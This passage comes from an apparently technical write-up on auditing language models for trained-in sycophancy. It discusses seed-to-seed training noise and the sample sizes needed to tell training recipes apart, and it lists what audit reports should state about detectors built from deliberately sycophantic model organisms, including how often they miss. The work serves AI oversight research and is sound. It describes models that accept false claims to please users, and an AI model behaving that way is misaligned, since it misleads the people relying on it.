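
These numbers are rough. With only three seeds, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between seeds runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Assuming the estimate of 4.4 points is correct, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to have a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes. A 3.2-point difference would require about 40 seeds per recipe, which was more than they could run.

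Training noise also depends on what one measures. Across the same three seeds, the models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. An auditor can't assume that sycophancy is stable because another behavior is, or because detection scores for a different trait barely changed.

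An auditor who reports that one finished model accepts 40% of false claims needs to account only for sampling error, because that model's seed is already fixed. Training noise matters when the auditor compares two training recipes, expects the result to hold after the developer retrains the model, or relies on a tool that researchers tested on other runs. Most audits based on a model's internals rely on such a tool, even when they examine only one model.

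### What an audit report should state about seeds

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing detection methods on organisms made in many different ways, and treating a matched and published measure of trait strength as a minimum standard. They also advise against drawing conclusions from any single organism. Their recommendations concern benchmarks and do not include a standard for seeds, but the evidence above suggests what an audit report should contain:

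- **The scope of the claim.** The report should say whether it covers one finished model or any model trained with the same recipe.
- **What the seed changed.** This could be the adapter's starting values, the order of the data, the choice of examples or some combination of them.
- **The number of training runs.** Repeated attempts on one model, new test prompts and additional layers do not count as further runs.
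- **How the tool was built.** If the auditor used a fixed direction, the report should name the runs it came from and give results on seeds that played no part in building it, including the worst result as well as the average.
- **The strength of the trait in every run.** This includes runs that failed to learn the trait and runs that the auditor excluded.
- **Both kinds of error.** Sampling noise and training noise should appear separately, with a note if nobody measured the second.

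When an audit finds nothing, its report should also say how often the tool detects the trait in models known to have it. Without that, "We found no sycophancy direction" is close to meaningless. A more useful statement would be: "The detector found no sycophancy in this model. It did find sycophancy in all ten sycophantic test models, which had the same base model and training recipe as the models used to build the detector, but different seeds. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 26% of such models. We have not tested it on models trained in other ways."
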